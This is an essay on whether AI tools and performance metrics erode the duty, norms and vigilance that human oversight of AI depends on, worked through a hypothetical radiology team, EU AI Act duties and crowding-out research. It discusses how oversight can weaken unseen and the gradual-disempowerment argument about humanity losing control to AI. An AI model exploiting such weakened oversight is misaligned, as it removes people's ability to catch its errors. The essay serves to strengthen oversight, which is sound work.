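# Can optimizing measurable outcomes crowd out the social norms that make oversight work?

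## The question and what human oversight depends on

Human oversight of AI means people monitoring, checking, correcting or stopping an AI system. Hospitals, insurers and public agencies rely on it where an AI makes or prepares decisions that can hurt someone, and the European Union is making it a legal duty. Oversight works only if the people responsible for it check the system's work carefully. Much of what motivates them to do so, such as a sense of what the work demands or the thought of what a colleague would say, is not covered by contracts or bonuses. Economists and psychologists have argued for half a century over whether payments, penalties and targets can weaken these motives. A newer question is whether an AI system that improves an organisation's measured results could also weaken them.

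Suppose a hospital installs an AI tool that reads head CT scans for bleeding in the brain. The tool marks suspect regions on each scan and estimates the probability of a haemorrhage. A radiologist looks at the scan and the marks, confirms or overrides the tool, and signs the report. A senior radiologist later audits some of the reports. In the first months, the radiologists read every scan as they always have and treat the tool as a second opinion. They occasionally disagree with it, and sometimes they are right. A year later, the department misses fewer bleeds, and reports reach the emergency ward in half the time. The radiologists still sign every report, but when the tool has marked nothing, most of them now only glance at the scan before signing. Nobody told them to do this, and a manager reviewing the monthly figures would find nothing wrong. Patients may well be better off than before,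 but the hospital has lost the part of the radiologists' work that would matter when the tool gets a scan wrong.

### The vocabulary, applied to the team

In this hospital, *human oversight* includes both the radiologist's reading of each scan and the senior colleague's audit. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a very similar CT example but divides the roles a little differently. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It stresses that oversight does not arise incidentally, so an organisation has to give someone the role, the training and the time. It puts the clinicians who use the tool in a "task layer" and the senior radiologist in an "oversight layer", but it also counts a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report for one patient as doing oversight in real time. An *overseer*,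 in the plain sense, is a person whose job includes checking an AI system's output or conduct, so everyone on the team who signs or audits is an overseer.

A *metric* is a measured quantity that an organisation uses to judge people or systems, such as the minutes the hospital tracks between a scan and its signed report. *Intrinsic motivation* is doing something for its own sake or because it seems right, rather than for a reward or to avoid a penalty, as when a radiologist reopens a signed scan because a shadow on it bothers her. A *social norm* is a rule people follow partly because they believe others follow it and expect them to. Until the hospital installed the tool, nobody in this department signed a scan without scrolling through all of it, and colleagues would have reproached a newcomer who did.

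*Professional duty* is the felt obligation to do a job properly, including the parts nobody checks. The radiologist acts on it when she examines the edges of the image, where auditors seldom look. *Trust* is a willingness to rely on another person or a system without checking for oneself. The emergency physician who starts treatment based on a signed report trusts that somebody read the scan. *Vigilance* is sustained attention to rare errors. The radiologist is vigilant if she reads the two-hundredth clear scan of the week as closely as the first.

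In a good department, social norms, interest in the work and attention overlap, but one can fail while the others hold. A radiologist may follow the norm because she fears her colleagues, even if she finds the work dull. Another may have a strong sense of duty and still miss a small bleed late in a night shift because her attention has flagged. So a hospital that finds its overseers checking less carefully does not yet know which of these has failed, and a remedy for fatigue would do little to restore a lapsed norm.

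Gaube and colleagues list motivation, along with knowledge, skills and behaviour, among the human factors that effective oversight depends on. Their most serious warning is about an illusion of human control, which arises when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. The CT team develops a similar illusion even though its radiologists keep all their powers, including the power to overrule the tool, because they have mostly stopped checking whether they should overrule it.

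### What EU law requires, and what leaves a record

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most detailed law on the subject. Its rules on oversight cover "high-risk" AI, which means broadly two groups of systems: those that form part of certain regulated products (Annex I of the Act) and those with certain sensitive uses (Annex III). Article 14 governs their design. In the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must also enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

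- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls *automation bias*;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt.

The Act also places duties on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which here would be the hospital. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must keep the system's automatic logs, where they control them, for at least six months. Neither article places any duty on the radiologist herself. The provision on automation bias comes closest to addressing her state of mind, but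 it only requires that she be enabled to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the tool, and she could be aware of it and still do so.

Much of this leaves a record. An inspector can ask for the logs, training certificates, a written assignment of roles and a demonstration of the stop button. The logs could show that a radiologist signed each report, and perhaps how long the scan stayed open on her screen. None of this establishes that she looked at the scan, since it can stay open while she thinks about something else. The rate at which radiologists override the tool doesn't establish it either, because the rate could fall if the tool has improved or if radiologists have stopped questioning it. A hospital could mix scans with known errors in with the real ones and count how many the team catches, but neither article requires that.

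The Act does come close to requiring the check itself for remote biometric identification systems. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm it, although EU or national law may lift this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. Even with this rule, an inspector can count the two confirmations, but whether both people actually looked at the match depends on their conduct.

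As of December 2026, none of these duties binds the hospital. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. The legal-blog summary *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) gives medical devices as an example of Annex I products, so the later date would apply to the CT tool. The earlier date applies to a tool that only ranks emergency patients by urgency, without diagnosing anyone, according to the European Commission's *Essential Services* page. The Commission considers an AI high-risk if it assesses risk and sets premiums for life or health insurance, but not if it handles health insurance claims, even though its decisions may affect what a patient receives.

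The amending regulation also exempts systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly, and sets a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems that public authorities will use. Providers and deployers now have to take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, rather than ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. Providers also still lack the technical standards that would make a phrase like "effectively overseen" testable. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law, lists only one finished harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development. Hospitals that introduce such tools before 2028 will therefore depend more than the Act's drafters intended on whatever already makes radiologists careful.

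### Where the worry comes from

Researchers in AI safety have mostly worked on *value alignment*, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. Jonker (2023), in *Automation, Alignment, and the Cooperative Interface*, contrasts this with *social alignment*, which concerns how even well-aligned machines may affect the way people cooperate. In one of Jonker's examples, an open office door signals that visitors are welcome because the occupant could have shut it, and an open-plan office removes that signal. Jonker calls the tools, rules and habits through which people cooperate the "cooperative interface", and argues that a technology can match its users' preferences without improving that interface.

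The CT team fits this description well. Before the tool arrived, a radiologist unsure about a shadow would walk next door and ask. Now she gets an answer sooner from the probability score, and misses the conversation in which an older colleague would have shown her what counts as a proper reading. Jonker argues that, for work in general, AI may help production by reducing the need for cooperation, and so leave workers fewer chances to practise it.

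Jonker also conjectures that AI shifts social capital, the advantage people draw from their place in a network, by replacing close working relationships with impersonal ones, as happened when algorithms displaced the traders in Chicago's futures pits. A second conjecture is that AI changes social norms, so that people come to treat one another more as they treat machines. For example, the female voices of digital assistants may affect what people expect of women. Jonker gives reasons for both conjectures but does not test them, and neither is about people who check an AI's work. The article gives a reason to look for harm outside the machine, but evidence that duty or vigilance declines has to come from elsewhere.

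In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider a far larger scale. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests reasonably well for two reasons. People steer these systems explicitly, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour and thought, which keeps them in line with human needs without anyone intending it. They call this second influence implicit alignment and say its importance is hard to recognise "because we have never seen its absence". If AI takes over the labour and the thinking, they argue, both kinds of influence weaken and the systems may drift away from what people want, in the worst case until humanity has permanently lost control of its future.

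A hospital department is a small and imperfect example of this, because Kulveit and colleagues describe machines displacing people, while everyone in the CT team keeps their job and still signs off on the work. But the idea still applies. Some of the department's good conduct came from people who would question an odd result, ring the ward, or refuse to sign, even when no protocol required it. If those people stay but stop doing these things, the department loses the benefit of human participation even though its staffing plan hasn't changed. Managers might let this happen because, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, firms that maintain strict human oversight would probably lose ground to competitors that hand more control to AI.

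### The argument in five premises

The worry is that deploying an AI system that raises measured performance can leave an organisation with weaker oversight than its figures indicate, and that this weakness causes harm. The argument for this has five premises.

1. **Oversight depends partly on motives that nobody measures or pays for.** The hospital pays for signed reports. The careful reading behind a signature comes, at least in part, from duty, from the department's norms and from interest in the work.
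2. **Incentives and measures can weaken such motives.** Economists call this *crowding out*. The best-known example is a group of day-care centres where more parents came late after the centres introduced a fine for lateness.
3. **Deploying AI and judging the work by metrics acts on overseers in a similar way.** When a tool does most of the detecting and a manager watches turnaround times, the radiologist may come to see her task as keeping reports moving.
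4. **The metrics would not show the loss.** Accuracy and speed describe what the tool and the team achieve together, so a gain in the tool can cover a decline in the readers.
5. **Neither better AI nor pay for checking makes the loss good.** A better tool would still make some errors that only an attentive person would catch, and a bonus for catching them would not bring back the care that used to come unasked.

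The third premise applies older research to AI, and much of the argument depends on it. Unlike a fine, which puts a price on one act, an AI tool sets no price. A radiologist who looks less hard at scans the tool marks as clear may simply have noticed that it is almost always right. In that case, her sense of duty could be intact despite her reduced attention, which calls for a different remedy.

The last two premises determine how much the loss matters. If it showed up in the hospital's figures, managers could act on it like any other fault. If a better tool or a bonus could repair it, the hospital would have only a temporary problem or an extra cost.

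The first two premises are also weakly worded. They are qualified with "partly" and "can", so a single sound example would make either of them true. The conclusion depends on a stronger claim, that the effect on working overseers is large enough that errors they would once have caught now reach patients.

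## What counts as crowding out and what only looks like it

Crowding out need not be as visible as in the day-care example, because an incentive can weaken a motive and still improve behaviour.

Suppose the hospital starts paying its radiologists a small bonus for every scan they read in full after the tool has marked nothing. A typical radiologist used to read 40 of every 100 such scans in full, out of duty and habit. The *price effect* is the change the bonus would produce if her motives stayed exactly as they were. Let it be 20 more scans. The money may also change how strongly duty moves her, so the whole effect has two parts:

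total effect of the incentive = price effect + effect of the change in her prior motive

If duty now accounts for 5 fewer scans, she reads 55. The bonus has crowded out part of her motive, yet the hospital gets more scans read carefully than before. If duty accounts for 20 fewer, she still reads 40, and a manager would conclude that the bonus had done nothing. She reads fewer scans carefully than before only if the loss of motive exceeds the price effect. If duty accounts for 30 fewer, for example, she reads 30.

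Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, a survey of fifty experiments, define crowding out by this comparison. An incentive crowds out a motive if its total effect is smaller than its price effect, and crowds it in if the total effect is larger. They call the crowding out "strong" if the total effect is negative. They also warn against the common mistake of inferring that an incentive crowded nothing out because it worked as intended. The right comparison is with what people would have done if the incentive had changed only their costs and benefits. Researchers can often calculate that from the payoffs in a laboratory game, but a hospital can't, because nobody knows how many more scans a radiologist would have read for the bonus if her sense of duty had stayed the same.

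### The presence of an incentive and its size

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call crowding out *categorical* when the mere presence of an incentive weakens the motive, and *marginal* when the motive weakens further as the incentive grows. In their model, a person decides how much to contribute to a shared project. Leaving aside her own share of the project's benefits, and using simpler letters than theirs, her gain from contributing one more unit is

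s + v × (1 + c + m × s)

Here, s is the subsidy she receives per unit, v is the strength of her motive before any subsidy, c is the categorical effect and m is the marginal effect. Under crowding out, c or m is negative. With no subsidy, both effects disappear and her gain is v.

If v = 10, c = −0.3 and m = 0, any subsidy, however small, reduces her motive by 3 units. A subsidy of 2 leaves her less willing to contribute than before (2 − 3 = −1), while a subsidy of 5 leaves her more willing (5 − 3 = 2). Heyman and Ariely found this pattern when they asked people about helping a stranger load a sofa into a van. A small payment made people much less willing than no payment, and a moderate one made them more willing.

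If c is zero and m is −0.05, each extra unit of subsidy adds 1 and takes away 0.5, so the subsidy works at half strength whatever its size. Raising it would do harm only if m were below −0.1. With either kind of crowding out, the loss grows with v, so it is largest among people with the strongest motives. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite three studies that measured people's motives separately and found this pattern. In a hospital, a badly chosen bonus would therefore do the most damage among the most careful readers.

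An experiment by Irlenbusch and Ruchala lets us estimate both effects. They had 192 German students contribute to a common pool, with no bonus, a low bonus or a high bonus for whoever contributed most. Without a bonus, the students contributed an average of 37 units, while a purely selfish player would have contributed 25. Contributions averaged 38 with the low bonus and 53 with the high one. If the bonus had simply added to the students' generosity, those averages would have been 42 and 62.

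From these figures, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes calculate that each extra unit of bonus raised contributions by 0.31 instead of 0.42, a marginal loss of 26%. Extending the same line back to a bonus near zero gives about 34.6 units, 2.5 fewer than the students gave with no bonus. This categorical loss is about a fifth of their original generosity. The high bonus clearly raised contributions, but only to slightly above the 50 units that selfish players would have given. The division between categorical and marginal effects is less certain because it depends on a straight line through two points.

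The mere presence of an incentive can also strengthen a motive. Cardenas ran a game in rural Colombia in which villagers drew on a shared resource, much as they did in daily life. A small fine for overuse reduced their use by more than the money could explain, and raising the fine had almost no further effect. Cardenas concluded that the fine worked by alerting the villagers that their choices affected everyone.

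### Looking during the incentive or after it

Psychologists and economists have mostly looked for crowding out at different times, according to *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* (Promberger and Marteau, 2013), which compares the two literatures. Psychologists typically reward one group for something people already enjoy, such as solving puzzles, then withdraw the reward and compare how long this group and an unrewarded group carry on. Economists usually compare the groups while the incentive is in place, although some also look afterwards. They start from ample evidence that people do more of what they are paid to do, and search for exceptions, such as a payment that reduces the behaviour it rewards.

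Psychologists wait until a reward ends to measure its effect on motivation, because while the reward lasts, the price effect may outweigh any loss of interest. Once the reward and its price effect are gone, any remaining shortfall in effort should come from lost interest.

The economists' test therefore detects only strong crowding out. Promberger and Marteau accept this limit in their review of trials that paid people for healthier behaviour, and count a payment that works as evidence against crowding out in the economists' sense. Under Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's definition, the same result does not rule out crowding out, because the payment may have weakened people's existing motives and so worked less well than it could have.

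A field experiment at the University of Zurich shows how the two tests can give different results. Each semester, students choose whether to give 7 francs to one social fund and 5 to another. Meier (2007), in *Do Subsidies Increase Charitable Giving in the Long Run?*, offered 600 randomly chosen students a match of 25% or 50% for one semester if they gave to both. That semester, the share giving to both funds rose by 1.7 percentage points in the matched group and fell by 2.7 points among the other students. Taken alone, that semester's result looks like an ordinary price effect.

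In the next semester, without the match, the share of students giving nothing was 4.1 percentage points higher in the matched group than in the comparison group, up from a gap of about one point before the experiment. The 4.1-point gap is only marginally significant, but an analysis that follows individual students across all three later semesters gives a firmer result. Students who had always given the maximum also cut back in the first semester after the match, to an average of 10.6 francs against 11.1 in the comparison group. They could not have been making up for extra giving during the match, because they were already giving the maximum. The effect faded after that semester, so the damage from the match seems to have lasted no more than about a year.

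The economists' test can also detect crowding out where the psychologists' test finds none, as when people behave worse under a fine but recover as soon as it is removed. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes distinguish incentives that change which motives a situation brings out from those that change what people learn to value. Effects of the first kind can end with the incentive. But *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (2024) found in eight laboratory experiments that incentive contracts can reduce voluntary cooperation even after the incentives have ended.

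If people do less of a task after a reward ends, that doesn't prove their motive has weakened. *The dynamic effect of incentives on postreward task engagement* (2017) reports experiments in which people did less immediately after a reward stopped, then returned to their original level or above it. The explanation that best fitted the results was that they wanted a break.

People may also resent losing the money. In *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, Esteves-Sorenson and Broce recruited volunteers to taste and rate cookies, paid some of them in one session and unexpectedly stopped paying in the next. Esteves-Sorenson told Madrian in an interview, *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*, that tasters paid 75 cents a cookie got through 62% more cookies than the unpaid ones and did not fall behind when the pay stopped. Their ratings did seem to become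 sloppier, which the researchers tentatively attribute to disappointment over the pay. Counting cookies alone would not have shown this, just as counting signed reports doesn't show whether the signers read them carefully. None of the more than 100 earlier tests that Esteves-Sorenson and Broce reviewed had reported all three of output, speed and time spent, so some of the disagreement in this literature may come from what researchers chose to measure.

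### Other reasons for careful work to decline

Careful work can decline, or appear to, while the motive behind it stays intact. Five explanations for this matter most for people who check an AI, and a hospital could test for each. Most of the tests use *sentinel tasks*, which contain a known, planted error. For the CT team, these would be scans with a confirmed bleed that the tool has left unmarked, mixed in with the day's work.

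*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to become less informative once an organisation uses it as a target. If the hospital rewards radiologists for scrolling through every scan to the end, some may flick to the last image and back. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave her pupils answers to a state test to improve her own rating. The law is about the measure, so it can hold even in a department where people care about patients as much as ever. To detect it, the hospital can compare the metric with another measure of the same work that nobody has a reason to game. If recorded scrolling goes up but the team catches no more sentinel bleeds, the metric no longer reflects the work. If radiologists were less motivated but weren't gaming the metric, both scrolling and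 catches would fall.

Effort can also move from unmeasured work to measured work. In the simplest version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides her attention between tasks, and how burdensome she finds the work depends only on the total. Up to some total, she is content to work for a fixed wage and will divide her attention however her employer asks. If the employer starts paying by results for the one task it can measure, she moves all her attention to that task, because the unmeasured one earns her nothing extra.

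Suppose a radiologist will work eight hours for a fixed salary, and the value of her day is the hours she spends reading carefully multiplied by the hours she spends finishing reports. If she splits the day evenly, as the hospital asks, it is worth 4 × 4 = 16. If the hospital pays a bonus for finished reports, she works nine hours and spends all of them on reports, so the day is worth 0 × 9 = 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of this. If the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract in their model is a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the worker doesn't mind risk. Unless the employer gives the two tasks to different people, it can protect the unmeasured task only by weakening the reward for the measured one.

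Nothing in the model changes what the worker enjoys or believes to be right. The model exaggerates the shift, because the worker in it has no particular attachment to careful reading. A radiologist with a sense of duty would probably give up only some of her careful reading. To distinguish this shift from crowding out, the hospital could give her a weekly session of careful reading with no time pressure and keep the speed bonus on other days. If the bonus only moved her attention elsewhere, she should catch as many sentinel bleeds in that session as she did before the bonus. If it weakened her sense that careful reading matters, part of the shortfall should remain.

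A department's average can also fall because its staff has changed. Careful radiologists may leave a hospital that rewards speed, and faster ones may apply. Meier raises the same problem about firms that match their employees' donations, since generous people may choose to work there. The Zurich experiment avoids this problem by assigning the match at random and following the same students from one semester to the next. A hospital can at least compare each radiologist with her own earlier record, and if nobody has become less careful, turnover explains the decline.

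A radiologist who has relied on the tool for years may have lost the skill to find a faint bleed without it. An announced exam separates ability from willingness, because everyone taking it has a reason to try. If she fails, she lacks the skill, whatever her motives. If she passes but misses similar bleeds in ordinary work, lack of skill isn't the reason. The exam can't show why she lost the skill, though. She may have lost the motivation first, since a radiologist who stops looking also stops practising.

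The hardest explanation to rule out is that she looks less because the tool is almost always right. Patients may be better off if she spends her time on difficult cases instead. To test this, the hospital could tell its radiologists, truthfully, that the tool performs badly on images from a new scanner. If their inattention was reasonable, they should go back to reading those images closely and continue to glance at the rest. Radiologists whose sense of duty has faded would probably read those images more closely too, if only out of fear of blame, but the change would be smaller. The best comparison is therefore with colleagues who read the same images and have never used the tool.

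### Three versions of the CT team

Imagine three versions of the CT team, A, B and C, whose members stay the same throughout. All three use the tool, and B and C also work under a bonus for speed. In each, the radiologists caught 90 of 100 planted bleeds before these changes and catch 60 a year later. The hospital then runs the tests, with these invented results:

| Planted bleeds caught, out of 100 | Team A | Team B | Team C |
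|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool and the bonus | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Ordinary work a year later | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Announced exam | 90 | 89 | 90 |
| Session without time pressure | 61 | 88 | 64 |
| Ordinary work after a warning that the tool fails on these scans | 89 | 66 | 65 |

Turnover cannot explain any of these declines, and the exam rules out a loss of skill. Goodhart's law doesn't explain them either, because nobody rewards the teams for catching planted bleeds. Team A checks as carefully as ever once it has a reason to distrust the tool, so its inattention was probably reasonable. Team B recovers when the clock stops, which suggests that the bonus had diverted its attention. The hospital could help Team A by telling it where the tool is weak, and Team B by dropping the bonus.

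Team C recovers in neither case, although its members can still do the work. A weaker motive is the most likely remaining explanation, but the tests do not show what weakened it. The radiologists might be exhausted, or angry about a staffing cut in the same year. To call it crowding out, the hospital would need to know that the bonus or the tool was responsible. Ideally, it would have introduced them in some departments, chosen at random, and not in others. Real departments would be harder to sort than these three, since one radiologist might be short of time, rightly confident in the tool and a little less conscientious than she used to be.

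An AI tool makes crowding out harder to detect than a fine does. A fine gives parents a reason to come on time, so if more of them come late, the price effect cannot be the cause. A tool that finds most bleeds leaves fewer for the radiologist to find, which gives her a reason to check less even if her sense of duty is as strong as before. A weaker sense of duty would also lead her to check less, so even a steep fall in checking after an AI tool arrives does not by itself show that a norm has eroded. Shorter reading times and fewer overrides cannot distinguish Team C from Team A, so researchers would need other evidence to support the argument's third premise.

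## How an incentive or a measure could weaken a motive

If a hospital could show that a bonus or an AI tool had made its radiologists care less about careful reading, it would still need to know how, because the remedy depends on the cause. Psychologists and economists have proposed several explanations. A reward might take away a person's sense that she chose the work, or the credit others give her for it. It might also change what she believes about her colleagues. These explanations differ in when they predict that a motive will weaken and in whether they require a payment. Introducing an AI tool need not involve paying radiologists, so an explanation that applies only to payments cannot support the argument's third premise.

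### Loss of autonomy

The psychologist Edward Deci reported in 1971 that rewards can undermine people's interest in a task. He and Richard Ryan later explained this with *cognitive evaluation theory*, which is now part of a broader account of motivation. *Self-Determination Theory and the Facilitation of Intrinsic Motivation, Social Development, and Well-Being* (Ryan and Deci, 2000) bases that account on innate needs for competence, autonomy and close ties with others.

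According to cognitive evaluation theory, people enjoy a task for its own sake when they feel competent at it and feel that they are doing it by choice. A reward, a deadline or a remark from a manager can affect both feelings. It is *controlling* to the extent that it pushes a person towards a particular result, and *informational* to the extent that it shows her how well she is doing. If she experiences it mainly as control, she starts to see it as her reason for doing the task, so her interest fades and she does less once the pressure is off. If she takes it mainly as good news about her ability, her interest grows, provided she also feels that the achievement was her own. Bad news about her ability can put her off the task even if nobody is pressing her.

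Suppose a radiologist gets a monthly report of how many bleeds she found that the tool had missed, and this month's number is three. The theory predicts that the report alone will encourage her, but that adding a demand to find at least three next month may cancel the benefit.

The main evidence is a meta-analysis of 128 studies by Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*. Its most informative measure is how much of an activity people do when they are free to do something else. Rewards for taking part lowered this by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing by 0.36, and rewards for doing well by 0.28. If the scores follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.40 means the average rewarded person does less than about two-thirds of unrewarded people. The smaller drop from rewards for doing well fits the theory, because people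 also learn from such a reward that they are good at the task. Rewards for taking part or finishing lowered people's reported interest in the activity less than half as much as they lowered how much of it people did.

The same meta-analysis found several cases in which motivation did not weaken. Positive feedback strengthened it, at least in adults. Unexpected rewards did not weaken it, and neither did rewards that people received whether or not they did the task. Rewards also had little effect on people's interest in tasks that were dull to begin with.

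A 1994 meta-analysis by Cameron and Pierce found that rewards did little to undermine intrinsic motivation. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, attribute that result to serious flaws in the analysis. Even if they are right about the effect, their explanation for it is less secure. For example, Phillips and Lord found in 1980 that rewards changed how competent people felt without changing their intrinsic motivation.

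The exception for dull tasks probably covers some of the CT team's work. A radiologist may find the search for a faint bleed absorbing, but probably not her two-hundredth clear scan of the week. If she reads those clear scans carefully out of duty, cognitive evaluation theory gives little reason to expect a bonus or a target to make her less careful, because the theory is about interest. Oversight may depend less on interest than on other motives such as duty.

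### Spoiled signals

People also do good deeds because they want others to think well of them. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, show how a payment can interfere with this. In their model, a person decides how much of a good deed to do by weighing its direct benefits and costs against its effect on her reputation. With some of their symbols simplified, she chooses *a* to make the following as large as possible:

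(v + g × y) × a − C(a) + x × [α × E(v | a, y) − β × E(g | a, y)]

For a radiologist who decides how many unmarked scans to read in full, the symbols mean the following:

- *a* is the number of scans she reads in full each day;
- *y* is the payment she gets for each;
- *v* is how much she values reading a scan properly for its own sake;
- *g* is how much she values money;
- C(a) is the cost to her of the time and effort;
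- *x* is how visible her conduct is, for example how likely colleagues are to hear of it;
- α is how much she wants to appear public-spirited, and β how much she wants not to appear greedy;
- E(v | a, y) is her colleagues' best estimate of *v* after they have seen how much she reads and what the hospital pays, and E(g | a, y) is their estimate of *g*.

A radiologist's colleagues can see how many scans she reads but not why. If the hospital pays nothing for reading more scans and everyone cares equally about reputation, only a stronger sense of duty can explain why one radiologist reads more than another. Once the hospital pays, she might be reading for the money. The payment also leads colleagues who care only about money to read more, so reading many scans no longer distinguishes the conscientious. A radiologist who read partly to earn her colleagues' respect now gets less of it for the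 same work.

Bénabou and Tirole calculate this reduction for the case where *v* and *g* are unrelated and follow bell curves of equal width among radiologists. At a payment of y, colleagues attribute a fraction 1/(1 + y²) of the difference between a diligent reader and an average one to duty. This fraction is 1 without a payment, a half at a payment of 1, and a fifth at a payment of 2. The table applies the formula to a department in which the average radiologist reads 10 scans a day out of duty, 2 more for each unit of payment, and up to 10 more for her colleagues' respect. These figures are invented, and they leave out the wish not to appear greedy.

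| Payment per scan | Scans read out of duty | Scans added by the money | Scans read for respect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 17 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0.4 | 20.4 |

The hospital has to pay nearly 5 per scan to get as much careful reading as it got without paying. Duty accounts for 10 scans throughout, so the total falls because the radiologists have lost a reason to act on their conscience in front of others. The hospital would be wrong to conclude that they had become less conscientious.

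Secrecy would not necessarily solve the problem. Bénabou and Tirole point out that the same equation can describe self-respect. People remember what they did better than why they did it, so they judge their own character partly by their past conduct. A payment makes that evidence harder to interpret too. They cite an experiment by Dana and colleagues in which many people who had seemed generous chose not to find out how their decisions affected others, and then acted selfishly. Similarly, a radiologist who only glances at a scan avoids learning whether she missed anything.

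People's worry about looking greedy adds to the damage and can make even a small payment backfire. The effect is strongest when people know much less about one another's desire for money than about their commitment to the task. It begins when the payment covers what the activity costs the person. For a busy doctor, that amount may be well above zero because it includes the value of her time.

The model also implies that some rewards do little harm. If everyone values a reward about equally, working for it doesn't show who is greedy. Bénabou and Tirole suggest this helps explain why charities thank donors with standard items such as mugs and umbrellas. If the people who care most about the work tend to care least about money, a small payment can make good work a clearer sign of commitment. Where conduct affects neither reputation nor self-respect, a reward has only its ordinary price effect.

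Evidence from everyday settings suggests that such harmless cases are common. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities*, a review of the research, finds that negative effects come mostly from surveys and laboratory experiments, where participants know they are being studied. Studies of people who did not know they were being studied usually found that incentives worked. The review suggests that people may report what they think sounds acceptable, and that they may see a small gift as thanks but cash as payment. In the model, too, people who feel watched have more reason to protect their image. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate the harm a bonus would do on an ordinary ward, although doctors who read each other's reports are also being observed by their colleagues.

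Public praise has a similar weakness, although no money is involved. If some people care much more about their image than others do, colleagues may suspect that a widely publicized good deed was done for show. In one version of the model, the benefit of publicity eventually grows only with the cube root of visibility, so a hospital would have to make careful reading eight times as visible to double the benefit.

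### What a manager's choice reveals

An incentive can also change behaviour by revealing what the person who set it knows or believes. In an earlier model by Bénabou and Tirole, a manager knows more about the job than the worker does, so the worker may infer from a generous bonus that the task is tedious or that the manager doubts the worker's ability. The day-care parents may have learned from a small fine that nothing worse would happen if they came late.

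In *Trust as a Signal of a Social Norm*, Sliwka (2007) models what employees learn about their colleagues when a manager chooses either to trust them or to control them, for instance with a piece rate or a minimum requirement. Some employees always act fairly and some always act selfishly. The rest are conformists, who act fairly only if they believe that most of the employees with fixed attitudes do. The manager has seen how earlier employees behaved, so she knows better than a newcomer which attitude is more common. Control protects her mainly against selfish employees, so she has more reason to use it if she expects many of them. Conformists can work this out, so when she controls them, they conclude that most employees with fixed attitudes are selfish, and they act selfishly too.

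In an invented example, a department has 100 radiologists. Fifty-six are always careful, 14 are always careless, and 30 are conformists, who do what they believe most of their colleagues do. A careful radiologist is worth 9 to the hospital if trusted and 10 if monitored. A careless one is worth 0 if trusted and 4 if monitored. If the manager trusts everyone, the conformists are careful and the department is worth 86 × 9 = 774. If she monitors everyone, the conformists conclude that most of their colleagues are careless and become careless too, so the department is worth 56 × 10 + 44 × 4 = 736. She therefore does better by trusting them, even though each radiologist would be worth more under monitoring if behaviour stayed the same. If the conformists had already known that most of their colleagues were careful, they would have stayed careful under monitoring, and the department would have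 been worth 86 × 10 + 14 × 4 = 916. The shortfall of 180 is entirely due to the conformists' mistaken belief about their colleagues, which they formed because they were monitored.

Conformists believe a manager's show of trust only because a pessimistic manager would lose too much by faking it. In a lax department, with 14 careful radiologists and 56 careless ones, the manager would get 484 from monitoring and only 396 from trust, even if her trust won over all the conformists. With these payoffs, trust is a credible signal when conformists make up between about 24% and 40% of the staff. With fewer conformists, even an optimistic manager would monitor, and with more, a pessimistic manager would pretend to trust her staff, so they would no longer infer anything from her trust. Sliwka shows that a manager can then make the signal credible again by raising fixed salaries, because a pessimist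 would not find the raise worth its cost.

The explanation depends on people being unsure how others behave. Radiologists who can see how carefully their colleagues read scans learn little from a manager's decision. Control can even strengthen the norm if most of the staff it drives away are careless and the conformists look only at the colleagues who remain.

Sliwka offers his model as an explanation for an experiment by Falk and Kosfeld (2006). One participant, the agent, had 120 points and decided how many to give to another, the principal, who received two points for each one given. Before the agent decided, the principal could require her to give at least 10 points or leave her free to choose. They interacted once and anonymously. A purely selfish agent would have given 10 points under the requirement and nothing without it. On average, agents gave 23 points when left free and 17.5 when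 the minimum was imposed.

Falk and Kosfeld attribute this to a dislike of distrust. Sliwka objects that the principal knew nothing about the particular agent, so imposing a minimum could only show a low opinion of the participants in general. *Can Contracts Signal Social Norms?*, a 2013 discussion paper, tested his explanation more directly. Before choosing a contract, principals in one setting learned how other agents had behaved, while principals in the other did not. Agents on a fixed wage worked nearly 50% harder when an informed principal had chosen it. The fixed wage was the same in both settings, so a dislike of control cannot easily explain the difference.

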